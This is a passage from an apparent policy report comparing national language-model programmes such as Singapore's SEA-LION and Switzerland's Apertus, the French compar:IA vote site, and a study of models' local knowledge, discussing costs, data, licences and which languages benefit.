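Singapore's government began planning SEA-LION in late 2022, mainly to learn how to train language models. The public agency AI Singapore pretrained the first two SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama would have been a stronger starting point, but its licence ruled out commercial use.

By SEA-LION's second version, companies were releasing better base models under looser licences, and leading models had grown too large for a government team to match with the text it could legally use. The project switched to training foreign models further, first at 8 billion parameters and then at 70 billion. The fourth version dropped to 27 billion because users in South-East Asia found larger models too expensive to run.

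| | Apertus 70B | SEA-LION v3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | Meta's Llama |
| Tokens in pretraining or further pretraining | 15 trillion | 200 billion |
| GPU hours | About 6 million | About 76,000 |
| Computing cost at $2 an hour | About $12 million | About $150,000 |

The price of $2 an hour is implied by the costs that Lu and colleagues list for two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1. Experiments and failed runs add to the cost. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final training run. That would put Apertus at $14 million to $48 million and SEA-LION's 70B model at no more than about $600,000, excluding salaries and data.

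SEA-LION saved money by building on work Meta had already paid for. Its 70B model was also fine-tuned mostly in English, on 12.3 million pairs of prompts and answers in English (73%) and 4.5 million in South-East Asian languages. This may be sensible, since skills learned in English carry over to other languages, but the training experiments suggest that it helps English more than Khmer or Lao.

The regional data were hard to get. Much of what the team wanted, such as information about migrant workers' lives and rural farming, was not online, so people had to collect it through interviews. Publishers raised their prices after copyright lawsuits against AI companies. There were also no good tests for Lao or Khmer, so the team had to build its own, called SEA-HELM. Thailand and Indonesia helped with data preparation and training, which led to local versions.

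Lu and colleagues describe SEA-LION's computing in detail but give no test scores comparing it with general models. They also cite Sarvam-1, a model for major Indian languages, as an example of how local models can serve a country better than global ones, again without scores. General models plausibly cover these languages poorly, but the Apertus results are a reason not to assume that a local model will be better.

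### Collecting judgments in French

France's Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate, DINUM, launched compar:IA in October 2024. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then names the models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with 89% of the prompts in French. In LMSYS Chat-1M, an earlier American collection of the same kind, 1.5% of conversations were in French.

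The collection is slightly larger than Community Alignment, and its voters are unpaid. But each voter judged only answers to their own questions, so it is harder to see where people disagree than in Community Alignment, which has shared prompts.

Licences let developers analyse answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, but not train on them. This limits how developers can use the votes, because DPO needs both answers as well as the vote. Of the 104 models on the site, 29 were proprietary. If the site picked two models at random, only about 52% of the pairs would contain no proprietary model, and the restricted open models would lower that share further. The restrictions don't apply to the prompts, so a developer could have its own model answer them.

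compar:IA doesn't ask voters who they are. The site needs no account, which encourages people to take part, but nobody can tell a pupil in Lyon from an engineer in Dakar. Pupils are probably numerous, because schools and universities use the site widely. Someone who wanted to know whether French and Senegalese voters prefer different answers about family life could not find out from these votes.

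There is also little evidence yet that the data have changed a model. In October 2025, the team surveyed people who had requested access. Of the 25 who replied, eight had used the data mainly for training. Termignon and colleagues report no before-and-after test of a model trained on the votes. Small datasets of this kind raised scores in CARE, so the lack of results probably has more to do with who has used the votes so far than with a flaw in the idea.

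### Do models know their own region better?

If developing a model in a region gives it better access to local knowledge, that would be an argument for regional programmes, but comparing overall scores could miss this benefit. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Telugu, Nepali, Chinese and French. They wanted to separate how well a model handles a language from how well it can access local knowledge through that language, because a test in the local language mixes the two.

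Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. The general questions, which need no local knowledge, came from Global-MMLU. The local questions came mostly from regional exams, and native speakers confirmed that they depended on knowledge of the culture.

The researchers then estimated the model's ability, θ, for each set and language. They assumed that

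probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − b)

where b is the difficulty of the question and σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward-model formula. A question has the same b in both languages, so difficulty cancels out when one subtracts a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. That gives three gaps:

proficiency gap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English

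local gap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English

knowledge gap = local gap − proficiency gap

Suppose a model gets 80% of general questions right in English and 70% in Arabic, and 60% of local questions right in either language. Its proficiency gap in Arabic is −0.54. Since it does equally well on local questions despite this gap, its knowledge gap is +0.54. Asking in Arabic therefore has an advantage on local questions, but the model's weaker Arabic cancels it out in the raw scores.

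The proficiency gap favoured English for every model in every language. It averaged −1.22 in Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources, and −0.54 in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases and was not clearly related to resources. Zhang, Fei and colleagues conclude that weak answers in a local language often reflect a model's poor command of the language more than missing knowledge.

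The direction of translation may explain some of this. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the local questions were mostly written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder to understand, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the local ones. Both effects increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

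Comparing models from different regions largely avoids this problem, because all the models answered the same translated questions. The table shows how much larger the local gap was in models from a region than in other models and splits the difference into its two parts.

| Models and home language | Models from the region | Difference in local gap | Part due to proficiency | Part due to knowledge |
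|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, in Chinese | 6 | +0.79 | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| United Arab Emirates, in Arabic | 2 | +0.94 | +0.34 | +0.60 |
| France, in French | 3 | +0.32 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Pan-European, in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek | 2 | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.01 |

A difference of +0.70 doubles the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The French difference of +0.30 would raise it to 57%. The two pan-European models had no extra knowledge advantage, perhaps because their developers spread their effort over many languages, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

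These figures compare each model's performance in its home language with its own performance in English, so they don't show that Chinese models answer questions about China more accurately than American ones do. A model could have a large knowledge gap because it answers questions about China poorly in English. Apertus's results on Swiss questions show that a model made in a country isn't always the most accurate on questions about that country.

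Regional exam questions are also public, and a Chinese developer's training text may be more likely to contain Chinese ones. That would raise Chinese models' scores in Chinese without improving their wider knowledge. Most of the models from China and France come from companies such as Alibaba and Mistral, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of where a model is made than of the effect of government programmes.

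Zhang, Fei and colleagues also tested five models whose developers had adapted a foreign base model to one language, an approach closer to SEA-LION's. All five had a smaller proficiency gap than general models in the same language. But the knowledge gap was 0.32 to 0.44 larger in the two Greek models and the Polish one, and 0.16 smaller in the Persian and Arabic models. The Arabic model was a version of AceGPT, and Nguyen and Ahmad had been unable to place AceGPT's survey answers near those of Arab countries. Adaptation improved command of the language in all five models, but improved local knowledge in only two.

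### What happens if the open releases stop?

Meta's restrictive licence for the first Llama led Singapore to train SEA-LION from scratch, and looser licences later led it back to adapting existing models. If Meta, Google and Alibaba stopped releasing strong models, programmes that adapt them would keep the models they had already downloaded but would not get better ones.

A programme that keeps an old base model can miss large gains made by newer ones. Among the base models that Xu and colleagues tested on Global-MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 52.7% and Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, scored 77.1%, so a programme that had kept the older model would have missed a gain of about 24 points. Further training in its own languages could recover part of that gain, though none of the five adapted models closed the gap between English and its own language.

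Apertus is a form of insurance against this, because the Swiss team has published its data and methods and could start again. Its latest 8-billion-parameter base model scored 56.0% on the same test, slightly above the old Llama. The finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scores below Llama 3.3, which anyone can already download. A government that only wants a usable model in an emergency might therefore be better off keeping a copy of Llama. Apertus offers more to a government that wants to keep improving a model, because Meta has not published the data needed to rebuild Llama.

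The loss would affect even Apertus. Its team used Qwen models to judge replies and to write some of the fine-tuning examples, and the replies for the 70B model's preference tuning came from a pool of 24 models. The team could keep using old models as judges, but these might limit Apertus as it improved. Human votes such as those from compar:IA could replace some of these judges, at least in French. Apertus would still depend on foreign hardware, since Switzerland trained it on chips from the American company NVIDIA.

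This kind of dependence also helps the regions. A latecomer can get for free a strong open model that cost the leader millions to build, which is the opposite of the process Merton described. This is why SEA-LION's 70B model needed about an eightieth of the computing used for Apertus. The regions can keep catching up this way only as long as companies find it worthwhile to give their models away.

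### The dispute over cost

One argument against national models is that they can score lower than free alternatives. Switzerland used millions of GPU hours to build a model that scores lower on knowledge of Switzerland than a free Google model with fewer than half the parameters. People can choose any assistant, and few will pick a weaker one because their government paid for it. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market among companies that buy access to language models. They also point out that commercial models are often replaced within a year, so a government has to keep paying to keep its model competitive.

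Supporters reply that the score of one model is the wrong measure. Lu and colleagues say that a country that trains models also gains engineers who know how to do it, can set its own rules on political subjects, and can keep public services running if a foreign supplier raises its prices, withdraws or fails in a crisis. They warn of "capability debt", meaning that a country that puts off learning may find it harder to catch up later, even if computing gets cheaper. The Apertus team also wanted to show that developers could respect the owners of their training text without giving up too much performance.

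Some of these benefits are hard to check. Nobody has published a figure for what Switzerland's engineers learned, and the value of insurance shows only in an emergency. Lu and colleagues are also judging a policy that several of them carried out. Even so, they call full pretraining "extremely costly and talent-intensive" and recommend that governments with limited means focus on post-training an existing open model. They also describe a chatbot for legal questions that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable.

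Estimates of the cost also vary with what they include. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run of Apertus comes to little more than a dollar per Swiss resident. Lu and colleagues suggest that a government planning to train a model from scratch should instead look at the market value of companies able to do it, which is many billions of dollars for the leading ones. The first figure leaves out staff and failed attempts, and the second includes investors' hopes for future profits, so neither can serve as a budget.

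Much of the dispute depends on what a government wants. If it wants better answers in its languages, the evidence favours producing data and tests and further training a strong open model, which are cheaper than training from scratch. Public datasets can also improve the assistants people already use, because foreign companies may train on them. If a government wants independence, adapted models provide only part of it, and the case for training from scratch is stronger. Copying a general model's post-training would weaken that case, because the country would own a model whose answers were shaped by someone else's model.

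### Who gains within a region

A national programme decides which of its country's languages get attention, much as a company does for the world's languages. Apertus gives unusually high priority to Romansh, a minority language with about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland and six written varieties. The first version's fine-tuning data contained about 46,000 Romansh examples, compared with about 6,200 in Swiss German dialects, which far more people speak, and 7,300 in all African languages combined. Romansh is a national language supported by schools, dictionaries and public institutions.

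The first Apertus translated from German into Romansh better than comparable models, but it mixed up the language's varieties. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues took 5,000 genuine texts in each variety, used software to translate them into German and trained the model to turn the German back into the original. The clumsy machine translation appears only in the prompt, so the model learns to write from the work of Romansh authors. The Norwegian fluency method protects a model's writing in a similar way. Both methods need few enough resources to be used for other small languages, provided that somebody has collected the texts.

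The new version served other languages less well. In translation from English into Filipino, the 8B model's score for similarity to a human translation fell from 60.2 to 47.5 out of 100, while its scores in French, German and Italian held steady or rose. Xu and colleagues tested Swiss languages with particular care. A team in Manila would probably not have released a model with the same loss.

The ten most common languages on the French site compar:IA include Latin, with 259 prompts, and Portuguese, with 234, but not Breton, Occitan or Corsican. Nothing suggests that anyone excluded these three, since their speakers all know French and the site is aimed at French speakers. But a developer who trains a model on this collection will improve its French and not its handling of France's other languages. SEA-LION, by contrast, set out to cover languages that general models handle badly, such as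 Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and its regional partners have a reason to keep covering them.

Lu and colleagues argue that a country that owns its model can keep the treatment of history and national identity consistent with national norms. Norms are a harder problem than languages, because someone in government has to say what they are, and opinions differed widely within every country that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed. A national model could bring answers closer to the views of the majority in the capital and further from those of people in a distant province.

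If Nigeria built its own assistant, it might well write better Hausa than a foreign one, and its answers would also have to reflect some position on whether having children is a duty towards society. The minority of Nigerians who don't think so might be better served by a foreign assistant that describes having children as a personal choice, or by a Nigerian one whose raters included people like them.
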